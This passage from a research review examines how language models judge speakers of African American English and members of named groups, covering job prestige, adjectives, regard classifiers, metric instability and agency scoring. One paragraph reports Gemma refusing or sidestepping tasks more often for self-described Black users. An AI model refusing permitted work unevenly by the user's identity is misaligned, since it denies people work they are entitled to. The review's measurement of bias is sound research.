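They then compared the probabilities of each job after the two versions:

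q(job) = (1/*n*) Σ log [ P(job | AAE text *i*) / P(job | SAE text *i*) ]

Here *n* is the number of pairs. If "cook" has a probability of 0.2% after the AAE version and 0.1% after the SAE version, the ratio is 2 and its natural logarithm is +0.69. If the probabilities are reversed for "professor", the ratio is ½ and the logarithm is −0.69. Logarithms give a doubling and a halving the same size but opposite signs, so they cancel out in the average. The ratio also removes the effect of how common a word is, because a model's general tendency to write "teacher" more often than "curator" raises the numerator and denominator alike.

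The average score over all 84 jobs was −0.046, so a listed job was typically 4% to 5% less probable after an AAE text. Hofmann and colleagues conclude that the models were less likely to associate AAE speakers with any job. This conclusion is slightly too strong, because the list contains only jobs that form a single token in every model's vocabulary. Some of the missing probability may have gone to unlisted jobs, such as "janitor" or "coal miner", the second of which takes more than one token.

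Cook, soldier, guard, singer, musician and comedian were among the jobs that leaned most towards AAE. Psychologist, professor and economist leaned most towards SAE.

A linear regression of prestige on these scores, covering 65 of the jobs, had a slope of −7.8. If one job's score is 0.1 higher than another's, meaning its association with AAE is about 10% stronger, the regression predicts that its prestige is 0.78 points lower. The scores account for about 19% of the variation in prestige.

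The experiment measured shifts in the probability of each job rather than assigning jobs to speakers, and most of these shifts were only a few per cent. A rough calculation from the published figures puts the drop in average job prestige from switching to AAE at about 0.02 points, assuming all the jobs started out equally likely. The slope therefore does not represent a 7.8-point gap between the jobs of AAE and SAE speakers, which would nearly span the scale. The direction of the effect is well supported, but its size is tiny. It could matter more in a system that always picks the most probable job, since a small shift can change which job that is.

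| Model | Slope | Variation in prestige accounted for | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | −8.2 | 29% | Yes |
| RoBERTa | −4.3 | 11% | Yes |
| T5 | −5.9 | 8% | Yes |
| GPT-3.5 | −0.9 | 2% | No |
| GPT-4 | Not measured | – | – |

*How a job's association with AAE relates to its prestige, from Hofmann and colleagues.*

OpenAI disclosed only the five most probable next words for GPT-4, too few to score every job. For GPT-3.5, chance could easily explain the slope. The finding about prestige therefore rests on three models older than ChatGPT. GPT-3.5 still linked AAE strongly with music and entertainment, an old stereotype about Black Americans. A prestige scale barely captures this stereotype because singers and musicians do not rank near the bottom.

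The slope was negative with all nine prompts, and when the AAE and SAE tweets were unrelated in content. One possible objection is that the translations remove slang as well as dialect. For example, "Why you trippin" becomes "Why are you overreacting?" Hofmann and colleagues tested whether any departure from SAE would have the same effect and concluded that it would not. Single features of AAE, such as "finna" for the near future, were enough to evoke negative adjectives. Indian and Appalachian English drew similar but weaker associations in preliminary tests, according to the University of Chicago's *AI is biased against speakers of African American English, study finds*.

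#### Adjectives for Black people and for AAE speakers

Hofmann and colleagues ran a similar test with 37 adjectives from a list that psychologists have used since 1933 to record Americans' ethnic stereotypes. This time they also tried prompts that named the group outright, such as *A person who is black is*.

| Model | Prompt names Black people | Prompt quotes AAE |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | dirty, suspicious, radical, persistent, aggressive | dirty, stupid, rude, ignorant, lazy |
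| GPT-3.5 | brilliant, passionate, musical, imaginative, artistic | lazy, aggressive, dirty, rude, suspicious |
| GPT-4 | passionate, intelligent, ambitious, artistic, brilliant | suspicious, aggressive, loud, rude, ignorant |

*The five adjectives with the strongest association, from Hofmann and colleagues.*

Post-training probably accounts for much of the contrast. GPT-3.5 was trained with human feedback, unlike its predecessor, GPT-3. On a scale from −2 (very unfavourable) to 2 (very favourable), the top adjectives for Black people averaged −0.2 in GPT-3 and 1.0 in GPT-3.5. The top adjectives for AAE speakers averaged −1.1 in GPT-3 and −1.0 in GPT-3.5, a difference that chance could explain. The feedback seems to have changed what the model wrote about Black people but not the traits it associated with AAE.

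In the job experiment, Hofmann and colleagues never asked the models for the job of a person labelled Black. The conclusion that the models gave Black people flattering adjectives and low-prestige jobs therefore combines results from two experiments that used different cues.

### Judging people by name and by dialect

Social scientists use language models to label thousands of posts and biographies, and companies use them to screen applicants. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) tested 19 models on this kind of work between January and March 2026 and collected over 4 million judgments. The models read a short text and answered yes or no to a question about the person, so the results show how they rate people when asked, but not how they would portray the same people in a story.

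The first experiment used brief self-introductions, such as "Hi, I'm Tyrone. I enjoy quiet moments at home. Routine suits me fine." Törnberg wrote 211 of them, inserted names typical of Arab, Asian, Black, Hispanic or White Americans, and asked 39 questions, including whether the person was intelligent, poor or hireable. The gap is the share of yes answers for a minority name minus the share for a White name in the same text.

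Most of these gaps were small. On average, the models rated people with Hispanic names as poor 2.2 percentage points more often than people with White names, but also as intelligent 3.6 points more often. People with Asian names scored 4.3 points higher on intelligence and 3.2 points lower on leadership. The largest penalty for Black names was 6 points, in self-discipline.

The second experiment used 15 self-introductions and 20 messages, each in an SAE and an AAE version with the same content. The gaps were much larger:

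| Judgment | Black name | Models with a significant gap | AAE | Models with a significant gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional tone | −0.9 | 1 | −77.4 | 19 |
| Educated speaker | −2.0 | 1 | −68.8 | 19 |
| Hireable | +3.1 | 0 | −30.5 | 14 |
| Self-disciplined | −6.0 | 7 | −14.8 | 9 |

*Average gaps in percentage points over 19 models, compared with White names or SAE, from Törnberg.*

The models also labeled AAE writers as poor more often than SAE writers, by 7.8 percentage points, whereas Black names raised the rate by only 0.5 points. The differences were most extreme for Llama 4 Maverick, which labeled 94% of the SAE texts and none of the AAE texts as professional in tone, and linked 22% of the AAE introductions and none of the SAE introductions with prison.

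The gap in professional tone is the largest and the hardest to interpret. Many people would say that a text containing "ain't" lacks a professional tone, whatever they think of its author. Törnberg argues that AAE follows rules as consistently as SAE, so the judgment reflects only AAE's low social standing. Both can be right, because a model that accurately describes the convention also passes on the ranking built into it. The gaps in hireability and intelligence (−17.9 points) are harder to defend, since both versions give the same facts about the person.

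The two experiments do not show that dialect is a stronger signal of *race* than a name is, because a dialect changes many words in a text rather than just one. Some of the dialect penalty could also be a response to nonstandard English in general, as with the dialect gaps that Tonneau and colleagues measured, and Törnberg included no other nonstandard dialect for comparison.

#### What "18 of 19 models" means

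Törnberg often summarises a result by the number of models that lean the same way. For example, 18 of 19 models rated people with Black names as more aggressive. If the models were independent coin tosses, a split at least this lopsided would occur about once in 13,000 tries. But the average gap was only 1.2 points, or roughly one extra yes for every 80 texts, and it was statistically significant in only one model. For gossipiness, the count was also 18 of 19, with a gap of 1.9 points that was significant in two models.

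The models are not independent either. All of them were given the same texts with the same 40 names per group, eight come from OpenAI, and their training data surely overlap. The names also carry other information. The Black women's names include Bessie, Hattie and Mable, which may suggest an older person, and the Arab names include Arlene and Rajesh. A quirk like this that affects one model will probably affect most of them. A count of 18 out of 19 is good evidence that the lean is not random noise, but it does little to show what causes the lean or whether it matters.

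Significance tests show the contrast between names and dialect more clearly. Törnberg made 2,964 comparisons in the name experiment, so chance alone could produce about 150 apparent effects at the usual 5% threshold. After a correction for the number of tests, 116 of the comparisons (4%) were significant. In the dialect experiment, 121 of 304 (40%) were significant.

#### Why hireability rises with names and falls with AAE

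All 19 models judged people with Arab names more hireable than people with White names, by an average of 7.6 points, and the gap was significant in 12 models. Every model also favoured Black names over White names, but none did so significantly. Asian names gained 3 points, a difference that was significant in two models, and Hispanic names gained nothing. The claim that models favour minority applicants is therefore secure only for Arab names. Using African American English, however, lowered hireability in every model.

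Törnberg suggests that post-training has overcorrected bias against minority names, the best-known form of the problem. In one field experiment, American employers responded more often to CVs with names such as Emily and Greg than to matched CVs with names such as Lakisha and Jamal. Developers can easily repeat that test on a model, and training against it may push the scores of minority names past equality. Text in African American English (AAE) contains no name or label for such training to target, so bias against it may remain.

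This explanation fits the earlier comparison of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, but Törnberg did not test it by comparing models before and after post-training. Overcorrection should also have helped Black names most, because auditors have paid most attention to them, yet the advantage for Arab names was more than twice as large. A simpler reason for the dialect penalty may be that the models treat standard English as a job qualification, which would put AAE speakers at a disadvantage even if race played no part.

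The texts probably enlarge both effects. A statement about enjoying quiet moments at home contains no information about a person's fitness for a job, so a model has almost nothing except a name or a dialect on which to base its judgment.

### Other dialect tests from 2026

*Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures* (Ullasci, Rondina and colleagues, 2026) tested three small, newer models on 15 sentences, each written in both AAE and SAE. The models were asked whether the writer was a software engineer or a janitor. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose janitor for 14 of the AAE sentences and 8 of the SAE ones. Llama 3.2 chose it for 3 AAE sentences and 1 SAE sentence, and Phi-4 Mini for 2 of each.

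Even Claude's gap is only moderate evidence, because chance would produce one that large about once in 30 tries, and the study made many comparisons. The sentence pairs are also uneven. One pair has "Things ain't easy" in both versions, and another changes "exhausted" to "tired as hell".

The models could also name any three jobs, which comes closer to free writing. They named musicians and construction workers more often for AAE sentences, and teachers, counsellors and journalists more often for SAE sentences. When Ullasci and colleagues asked about the writer's background, Claude and Llama often inferred little formal education and a working-class origin from AAE. Given the same content in SAE, they more often replied that a short text was not enough to tell. Part of the difference is that the models required less evidence to infer a writer's class from AAE than from SAE.

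Instructions had mixed effects. Telling Claude to ignore dialect raised its count of software engineers among AAE speakers from 1 to 6. Llama's count of janitors rose from 3 to 7 when it was asked to reason step by step about whether dialect was influencing it.

#### Rating two people side by side

Employers usually compare applicants with one another, and comparison may increase dialect bias. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three models rate the 2,019 tweet pairs that Hofmann and colleagues used. The models scored 12 traits, such as intelligence and sophistication, from 1 to 5. The prompts showed each tweet either alone or next to its counterpart in the other dialect.

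The study expresses the gap as an *effect size*, the average difference between the SAE and AAE scores divided by the standard deviation of those differences. When the models rated tweets alone, SAE tweets scored better on nearly every trait. The effect size for articulateness was 0.6 to 0.7, a moderate gap. When the models rated the tweets side by side, most gaps grew, and in DeepSeek-V3 they grew by 52% on average. But in some other versions of Llama, the gaps did not consistently widen.

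This design may exaggerate the effect of dialect on hiring. The two tweets express the same thing in different words, so only the wording can explain a difference in the model's scores. Real applicants also differ in experience, which could outweigh the effect of dialect, though dialect could still determine the outcome in close cases.

Kondapally and colleagues also added labels naming each tweet's dialect. When the tweets were presented side by side, the labels increased the gaps in DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini. This result does not contradict the favourable adjectives that Hofmann and colleagues found, although Kondapally and colleagues present it as contrary to earlier work. Hofmann and colleagues got those adjectives from prompts that named a race and quoted no AAE, whereas Kondapally and colleagues named the dialect and kept the AAE text.

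#### Stating an identity and sounding like one

*Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) compared users who state their group with users who write in its dialect. Two models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B, completed Wikipedia sentences about politics, religion, race and gender from their openings. The user either claimed to be a Black, White or Singaporean man, or gave the instruction in AAE, Singlish (Singapore's colloquial English) or standard English.

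A regard classifier scored how negatively each completion portrayed its subject, on a scale from 0 to 1. Compared with the White condition, negativity fell by 0.005 when the user claimed to be Black and rose by 0.006 when the user wrote in African American English (AAE). These shifts are very small, and they measure the portrayal of subjects such as anarchism in Algeria, so they cannot show that a model ranked the *user* lower.

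Refusal rates changed more. Gemma declined or sidestepped the task 7.5 points more often for a self-described Black user than for a self-described White one, but only 0.6 points more often for a user who wrote in AAE. This again suggests that stating an identity makes the model cautious in a way that dialect does not. But each dialect condition used only one rewritten instruction, so its wording could explain the result.

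### Stated income

Most of these studies treat class as something a model infers. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, stated it in the prompt. They asked three small open models questions from 20 occupations and added a line giving the user's income level, race or gender. They scored the answers with two readability formulas, which combine sentence length and word difficulty. Stated income changed the reading level of all three models' answers, while race and gender mostly did not. Adding the user's occupation generally narrowed the differences.

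Fuentes and Mueller also measured what the models computed before answering. While it processes text, a model represents each token as a long list of numbers. The researchers averaged these lists over sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years", and over sentences by self-described beginners. Subtracting the second average from the first gives a direction that represents expertise. A user's message has an *expertise score*, which is its position along this direction.

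Pushing the models along this direction, to test whether it mattered, made their answers more complex. In a separate hiring task, it raised the share of applicants Gemma-2-2B accepted from 50% to 75%. Race affected the expertise score even where the answers looked alike, but the models ranked the groups differently. Gemma-2-2B gave White and Black users higher scores than Hispanic and Asian users, while Gemma-2-9B gave high scores to low-income, Hispanic and Black users.

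### Good jobs for nearly everyone

Any comparison of prestige between groups has to allow for a general inflation of job status. Bian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion*, had eight models invent characters for simulated group chats and sorted their jobs by an international classification:

| Type of job | Models' characters | World workforce | Mentions in books |
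|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals | 27–62% | 10.4% | 52.2% |
| Managers | up to 13.5% | 3.5% | 13.6% |
| Farm work and simple manual jobs | 0.7–6.4% | 40.2% | 1.7% |

*Distribution of jobs, from Bian and colleagues.*

Books may explain much of this. They mention lawyers far more often than farmhands, and a model trained on them will tend to do the same. However, comparing the model's text with the world workforce makes the inflation look larger, because many workers farm in poor countries. Text that a model writes in English may be set in an American city, and the inflation would look smaller against American figures.

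Smaller samples show the same tendency. All ten personas that GPT-4o generated for *The Impostor is Among Us* (2025) had white-collar jobs, among them a chief executive, a data analyst and a UX designer. Neither study compared ethnic groups.

When a model inflates the prestige of characters' jobs, comparing its output with labour statistics can hide a gap between groups. Suppose that the real average prestige is 5.0 for group A and 4.5 for group B, and that a model's characters average 6.5 and 6.1. The model appears to favour group B because it has raised that group by 1.6 points and group A by only 1.5. In the stories themselves, however, group B's characters still average 0.4 points below group A's. Wang and colleagues' class results for labelled Black people follow this pattern.

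Broad job categories can also hide differences in prestige. Surveys usually rank dentists above teachers, but the international classification counts both as professionals. A tally of professionals would therefore miss the difference between the many Black and Hispanic teachers and the Asian dentists in Llama 3.1's text.

If nearly all characters have high-status jobs, a gap between social groups also has little room to appear. Researchers could avoid this by asking the model to describe the whole staff of a hotel, which has to include both a manager and cleaners.

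## Regard: how highly a text makes a reader think of a person

Prestige scores rank the jobs in a text but ignore how the text describes the people who hold them. Two teachers have the same prestige score even if one is brilliant and the other drinks at work. Sheng, Chang and colleagues (2019) introduced *regard* in *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter* to capture the overall impression. A sentence has positive, neutral or negative regard depending on how it makes most people think of the person it describes. By their definition, a model is biased against a group if its sentences make readers think less highly of that group than of another.

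### Regard and sentiment

Earlier studies had used *sentiment* to look for bias. Sentiment is how positive or negative the wording of a text is overall, whoever it is about. VADER, a common sentiment tool, looks up a rating for each word and adjusts the total for context. Its verdict and a reader's regard can differ:

| Sentence | Sentiment | Regard |
|---|---|---|
| The man worked as a pimp | Often neutral | Negative |
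| XYZ was a pimp and her friend was happy | Positive | Negative |
| XYZ, known for his kindness, had died alone | Negative | Positive |
| XYZ was very bright and was always helpful | Positive | Positive |

*Examples from Sheng and colleagues and, in the first row, Haq and Saldías. "XYZ" stands for a member of any group.*

Most readers think badly of pimps, but a tool based on word ratings may score a sentence that calls someone a pimp as neutral, because "pimp" is not an emotional word. Adding that the pimp's friend is happy makes the wording more positive but doesn't improve anyone's opinion of the pimp. Similarly, a sentence about a kind man dying alone is sad, but it doesn't make him less admirable.

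Regard and sentiment differ most in sentences about work. When people rated the same sentences for both, the correlation was 0.95 for sentences about someone's reputation and 0.70 for sentences about jobs. VADER's sentiment scores matched the human regard ratings less closely, with correlations of 0.69 for reputation and 0.54 for jobs. Descriptions of a reputation tend to contain adjectives such as "kind" or "lazy", while job descriptions usually have plain wording, so readers have to make the judgment themselves.

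### Prompts, ratings and the classifier

Sheng and colleagues wrote ten sentence openings for language models to complete. Five were about occupation, such as "XYZ worked as" and "XYZ earned money by", and five were about respect, such as "XYZ was known for" and "XYZ was regarded as". They replaced XYZ with a reference to a woman, a man, or a Black, White, gay or straight person.

Three people then rated each of 360 completed sentences. The researchers had changed the group back to "XYZ" so that the raters' own attitudes to the group could not affect the ratings. Raters could also call a sentence mixed or meaningless, but the researchers kept only the 302 sentences that most raters had called positive, neutral or negative. Agreement on regard across these three categories was 0.67, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. Agreement on sentiment was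 0.60, so regard was at least as easy to rate consistently.

To score new text automatically, they trained a classifier on 212 of the sentences, starting from BERT, an earlier Google language model. It labelled about 79% of the test sentences correctly, over 20 percentage points better than the alternatives they tried. The test set had only 30 sentences, so the classifier's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere between 63% and 90%.

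Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, offers a ready-made tool called *Regard* that compares two lists of texts. The tool comes with a later version of the classifier. Recent studies use a version with a fourth label, "other".

### How researchers compute group gaps

A gap in regard is a difference between two groups' shares of a label. Raj, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Debias It Yourself*, gave the original prompts to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model that has been through post-training, and collected 500 completions per group for each type of prompt:

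| Prompts | Group | Negative | Neutral | Positive | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respect | Black | 34.2% | 2.0% | 62.0% | 1.8% |
| Respect | White | 11.8% | 12.8% | 71.4% | 4.0% |
| Occupation | Black | 0.4% | 66.2% | 33.2% | 0.2% |
| Occupation | White | 0.2% | 72.0% | 27.8% | 0.0% |

*Regard labels for Llama's completions, from Raj and colleagues.*

For the respect prompts, negative regard was 22.4 points more common for Black people. Tenorio, Bhaila and Wu (2026), in *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?*, summarise the gaps in all three main labels with one number:

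mean gap = (|Δ positive| + |Δ neutral| + |Δ negative|) / 3

Each Δ is one group's share minus the other's, and the vertical bars remove the sign. For the respect prompts in the table, the formula gives (9.4 + 10.8 + 22.4) / 3, or 14.2 points.

An unsigned gap doesn't show which group did worse. Raj and colleagues told Llama to use exercises that psychologists teach for reducing prejudice, such as imagining someone who defies the stereotype. Negative regard in the respect completions fell from 34.2% to 1.0% for Black people and from 11.8% to 9.0% for White people, so the gap reversed. But the average unsigned gap in negative regard over their three pairs of groups (Black and White, men and women, gay and straight) only changed from 8.9 to 9.0 points.

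### Results from 2019 and 2026

The original study tested GPT-2, which OpenAI released that year, and an older Google model. With prompts about both respect and occupation, GPT-2's completions showed more negative regard for Black people than for White people, and for gay people than for straight people. Regard was more negative for men than for women with respect prompts, but the reverse was true with occupation prompts, partly because GPT-2 often described women as prostitutes. The gaps in negative scores were smaller with VADER than with the regard classifier, so a study relying on sentiment would have understated the bias.

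Llama's results suggest that the gap on respect persists in at least one newer model, while the gap in negative regard for jobs has almost disappeared. Only two of the 500 occupation completions about Black people had a negative label, compared with one about White people. One of those two described someone who earned money "by participating in a popular social media challenge", which is not really demeaning.

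Tenorio and colleagues used different prompts and three small Google models without post-training. On one set of prompts, texts about Black people showed positive regard 1.8 to 3.6 points more often than texts about White people, but positive sentiment 0.5 to 2.6 points less often. A researcher who looked only at positive labels would therefore conclude that White people were disadvantaged if they measured regard, and that Black people were if they measured sentiment. The texts about Black people also showed negative regard 3.3 to 3.8 points more often, because fewer of them were neutral. Averaging the labels into one score per group would largely hide this pattern.

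Haq and Saldías, who compared users' stated identities with their dialects, used the original Wikipedia passage as a baseline. They subtracted its regard score from the score of the model's version, because an accurate sentence about a crime will have negative regard whoever writes it. Their measure shows whether the model's version is more negative than its source, but it doesn't capture any bias in Wikipedia itself.

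### Three hard cases

#### An honest job with low prestige

In their instructions to raters, Sheng and colleagues gave a hotel waitress as an example of neutral regard and a hospital doctor as an example of positive regard. They noted that jobs rated negative were typically illegal or sexually explicit. Low prestige alone therefore doesn't make a job's rating negative.

That rule is reasonable, since waiting tables doesn't reflect badly on anyone's character. But it makes regard a poor measure of occupational ranking. If a model made every member of one group a waiter and every member of another a doctor, neither group would have any negative labels. The difference would appear only in the positive share, so a study that reports only negative regard would miss it. In Llama's completions, the positive share for jobs was 5.4 points higher for Black people, a gap that could be due to chance.

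#### A report of discrimination

The invented sentence "The bank refused Denise a loan because she is Black" has negative wording, but it reflects badly on the bank, not on Denise. The labelling instructions support a neutral label, because they treat being murdered by a neighbour as neutral on the grounds that it happens to a person and reveals nothing about their character. Regard should therefore handle reports of discrimination better than sentiment does.

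The classifier doesn't reliably follow that principle. It gave negative labels to Llama's sentences about a Black person "regarded as an outcast in their community" and a gay person regarded as "a marginalized individual". This is partly because the instructions also tell raters to assume some truth in a description. That assumption works for someone "described as a smart person", who probably is smart, but a person regarded as an outcast may be one only because the neighbours are prejudiced.

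The prompt "was regarded as" encourages sentences that report prejudice because it leads into other people's opinions. Llama's 34.2% corresponds to 171 sentences about Black people, and someone would have to read them to separate reports of prejudice from expressions of it. Even if most were reports, a model that repeatedly portrayed Black people as outcasts would give readers a narrow, stereotyped picture of them, but this would not be evidence that the text encourages contempt.

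#### A warm but condescending portrait

The praise for the Mexican American roofer in the opening example would raise a regard score, even though "surprisingly well" is condescending. The condescension is hard to detect partly because it depends on who the person is. "XYZ speaks surprisingly well" could be a compliment to a shy teenager, and the original raters saw only "XYZ".

Sheng and colleagues' instructions to raters covered descriptions that divide opinion, such as a man who is accommodating and does what others tell him. But before training the classifier, they removed the sentences that most raters had called mixed, so the classifier had no mixed category.

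Other researchers treat condescension as a separate problem. *Patronizing and Condescending Language Detection in English and Mandarin* (2026) describes it as language that conveys a superior attitude without open aggression, often unconsciously. In *Don't Patronize Me!* (2020), all the models built to detect condescension performed poorly on one of its warmer forms, a category called "the poorer, the merrier", which covers passages that present hardship as making people happier or better.

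### When the settings change the verdict

In *Challenges in Measuring Bias via Open-Ended Language Generation*, Akyürek, Kocyigit and colleagues (2022) tested how much a finding of bias depends on the researcher's choices. For gender, they divided the average score of texts about women by the average score of texts about men, so a ratio of 1 means no difference.

Depending on the metric, a researcher could have found a clear bias against women or almost none. When GPT-2 continued sentences from Wikipedia, the ratio for toxicity, a measure of offensive language, rose from 1.07 after 10 tokens to 1.43 after 50. As the continuations got longer, the sentiment ratio hardly changed and regard for women fell slowly.

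The results also depended on the tool and the settings. On one set of GPT-3 texts, one toxicity tool gave a ratio of 1.83 and another gave 0.85, which reverses the conclusion. With 10-token continuations from GPT-2, lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.6 changed which sex had the more toxic texts.

For race, the measured difference in toxicity depended on which texts were counted. Akyürek and colleagues generated 20 continuations per prompt. When they counted only the most toxic continuation, texts about Hispanic and Latino Americans were 1.32 times as toxic as those about European Americans, but the ratio fell to 1.05 when they counted the ten most toxic.

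The clearest reversals concern toxicity and gender, so they don't show that regard is equally unstable. In the GPT-3 tests, the regard ratio stayed between 0.98 and 1.04 across two sets of prompts and four combinations of settings. But the study used only one regard tool, so it couldn't test whether another would give similar results. The study recommends reporting several metrics, tools and settings side by side, and having people rate some of the texts.

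Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, ran ten audit tools on ten recent models. Eight tools detected gender bias connected with occupations, but their rankings of the models agreed no better than chance. The sample was too small to rule out weak agreement, and regard was not among the tools. Still, the result is a good reason not to call one model fairer than another based on a single score.

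### Stereotypes in positive language

A text can also stereotype people while speaking well of them. In *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models*, Dunlap and McCoy (2026) had three models write 1,000 interviews each, in which the model played an African American man or woman from a particular city telling their life story. They compared these with 272 real interviews with speakers of African American English.

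Dunlap and McCoy read ten interviews from each model and found recurring themes: single-parent homes, poverty, gangs, and escape through basketball or the army. The characters also spoke of pride in Black history and of mentoring young people. On VADER's sentiment scale from −1 to 1, the average sentence scored 0.135 in the real interviews, 0.146 for Gemma 2, 0.160 for Llama 3 and 0.260 for GPT-4o-mini.

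The researchers conclude that the models expressed stereotyped content in an extremely positive manner. That description fits GPT-4o-mini much better than the other two models, whose scores were close to the human average. The researchers didn't count the themes in the real interviews or ask the models for White people's life stories, so the study can't show how far the models exaggerated these themes or whether they used them only for Black characters. It does show that text with a favourable sentiment score can still contain stereotypes.

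They did not measure regard, but a regard measure would probably have missed the problem too. In one of Gemma's interviews, the speaker calls her mother "a pillar" who "worked her tail off at the post office", while her father "wasn't always around". Readers will think well of the mother, but the stereotype lies in how often the same family appears.

The distinction between stereotyping and *disparagement* in *On Measures of Biases and Harms in NLP* (Dev, Sheng and colleagues, 2021) explains this gap. Disparagement reinforces the idea that a group is less valuable or less deserving of respect, and regard is much closer to a measure of this. A set of stories could score well on regard for every group and still show each group leading only a few kinds of life.

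### What a classifier trained on older text may miss

The original classifier was trained on single sentences generated by 2019 models, including sentences about pimps and prostitutes. Newer models rarely write such sentences, as Llama's occupation results show. A classifier that mainly separates crude insults from praise will detect few differences when nearly every sentence is neutral or positive. The remaining differences may be between kinds of praise, such as "brilliant" and "resilient", and the classifier would label both positive.

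The classifier is also hard to apply to long texts. Sheng and colleagues set it to read at most 50 tokens, and a modern profile or reference letter is usually much longer. Scoring such a text sentence by sentence would miss anything that depends on the whole text, such as a character who is often praised but never makes a decision.

The classifier may also be biased. It gave a negative label to a sentence about a gay person who earned money "performing as a drag queen and comedian at local events". Some readers would agree with that label, but many would not. Researchers can test for one form of this bias by changing only the group word in a sentence and scoring it again. If "Black" gets a lower score than "White" in otherwise identical sentences, part of the measured gap comes from the classifier rather than the model that wrote the text.

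## Agency and power: who acts and who is acted on

Two characters can have the same line of work and equally warm descriptions while only one of them makes things happen. *Laissez-Faire Harms* (Shieh, Vassel and colleagues, 2024) quotes a story by PaLM 2, an older Google model, in which an American software developer named John teaches his new Indian colleague, Priya, how the company develops software and helps her adjust to American work culture. Priya is grateful, learns quickly and becomes "a valuable asset to the team". A count of jobs would miss the difference in their agency because both work in software, and a regard classifier would probably miss it too because both are described positively.

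*Agency* is the degree to which a text shows a person deciding, leading and achieving. *Power* is control over other people. A woman who sails round the world alone has a lot of agency but no power over anyone, while a king who leaves every decision to his ministers has power but shows little agency.

### Scoring people by their verbs

Sap, Prasetio and colleagues (2017), in *Connotation Frames of Power and Agency in Modern Films*, measured power and agency through verbs. A *connotation frame* records what a verb implies about the people it connects. Someone who *implores* a tribunal to show mercy has less power than the tribunal, whereas someone who *demands* mercy seems to have authority over it. A person who *determines* things seems more active than one who *experiences* them.

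Three crowdworkers labelled each verb, 1,700 for power and 2,000 for agency. They saw placeholders, as in "X rescued Y", so that a character's gender could not influence the label.

To score a whole text, a program has to find its characters, work out which names and pronouns refer to the same person, and identify who does what to whom. *Using Riveter to map gendered power dynamics in Hades/Persephone fan fiction* (2025) describes Riveter, a tool that does this. *Framing War Across Languages* (2026) applied Riveter to Wikipedia's accounts of wars and scored each verb +1, 0 or −1 for its *agent* (the one who acts) and its *theme* (the one acted on). In "Jack trapped Alice", Jack is the agent and has more power than Alice.

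Here is an invented story about two engineers, Ellen and Rosa:

| Sentence | Power | Agency |
|---|---|---|
| Rosa waited for the test results. | – | Rosa −1 |
| Rosa implored Ellen to help. | Rosa −1, Ellen +1 | Rosa 0 |
| Ellen assessed the damage. | Ellen +1 | Ellen +1 |
| Ellen rescued Rosa. | Ellen +1, Rosa −1 | Ellen +1 |

*The scores are illustrative, but follow the researchers' own examples where these exist.*

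Ellen's three power scores add up to +3, an average of +1, and Rosa's two add up to −2, an average of −1. Agency scores, which count only the person acting, average +1 for Ellen and −0.5 for Rosa. They have the same job, and no sentence criticises Rosa.

Sap and colleagues found that 78% of the verbs implied high agency and only 11% low agency, so the average verb scores nearly +0.7 on this scale and an average of zero isn't neutral. A character who averages +0.2 is unusually passive. For power, 73% of verbs favoured the agent, so a character's score depends heavily on how often the writer makes that character the subject of a sentence.

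The labels for single verbs are unreliable. Agreement between crowdworkers was only 0.34 for power and 0.27 for agency, on a scale where 1 is complete agreement. But most disagreements were mild, since pairs of crowdworkers agreed at least 94% of the time if a middle label counts as agreeing with either extreme. Context also matters, so *Multilingual Contextual Affective Analysis of LGBT People Portrayals in Wikipedia* (2020) showed its annotators verbs with real subjects and objects, such as a firefighter rescuing a boy. Even then, a verb score misses information in other words, such as the authority that "chief engineer" gives Rosa in "Rosa is the chief engineer."

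Sap and colleagues tested their labels on 772 film scripts. Men were more often the subjects of high-agency verbs, and women of low-agency ones. Main characters did not always score high on agency. Cinderella, for example, scored far below Elsa in *Frozen*. The film study compared men and women, but the method works for any groups that a program can tell apart.

### Agentic and communal sentences

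In *White Men Lead, Black Women Help?*, Wan and Chang (2024) classified whole sentences instead of verbs. *Agentic* sentences show someone achieving, influencing others or starting things. *Communal* sentences show someone caring, assisting or maintaining relationships. In one pair of examples, the agentic sentence describes a person "in charge of people and projects", and the communal sentence describes someone who was "a part of" teams and projects.

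The study used 5,400 prompts to request biographies, professor reviews and reference letters from three models. A typical prompt requested a biography of Keisha, a 30-year-old Black female chef. The prompts for different groups contained the same occupations or academic departments, so differences in assigned jobs could not explain a gap in agency. But each prompt contained both a name and a racial label, so the study can't separate their effects.

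Wan and Chang built a classifier by having ChatGPT rewrite sentences from Wikipedia biographies in an agentic and a communal version. Two people checked the results, which left 3,724 sentences. A model trained on them labelled 92% of the test sentences correctly, compared with 47% for lists of agentic and communal words. But the test sentences were also ChatGPT's rewrites, written to be either agentic or communal, so ordinary sentences are probably harder to classify. The classifier also had no neutral category for a sentence such as "She was born in Ohio".

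| Text | Model | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biography | ChatGPT | 41.8% | 36.4% | 39.1% | 44.3% |
| Biography | Mistral | 57.9% | 54.1% | 51.9% | 57.0% |
| Biography | Llama 3 | 55.8% | 51.4% | 52.5% | 56.7% |
| Professor review | ChatGPT | 34.6% | 31.4% | 35.8% | 35.9% |
| Professor review | Mistral | 46.1% | 40.0% | 38.0% | 42.1% |
| Professor review | Llama 3 | 42.6% | 32.7% | 36.9% | 41.8% |
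| Reference letter | ChatGPT | 57.5% | 54.5% | 55.3% | 55.0% |
| Reference letter | Mistral | 51.6% | 48.5% | 50.4% | 51.2% |
| Reference letter | Llama 3 | 60.6% | 54.6% | 57.2% | 58.9% |

*Average share of agentic sentences, from Wan and Chang. The rest are communal.*

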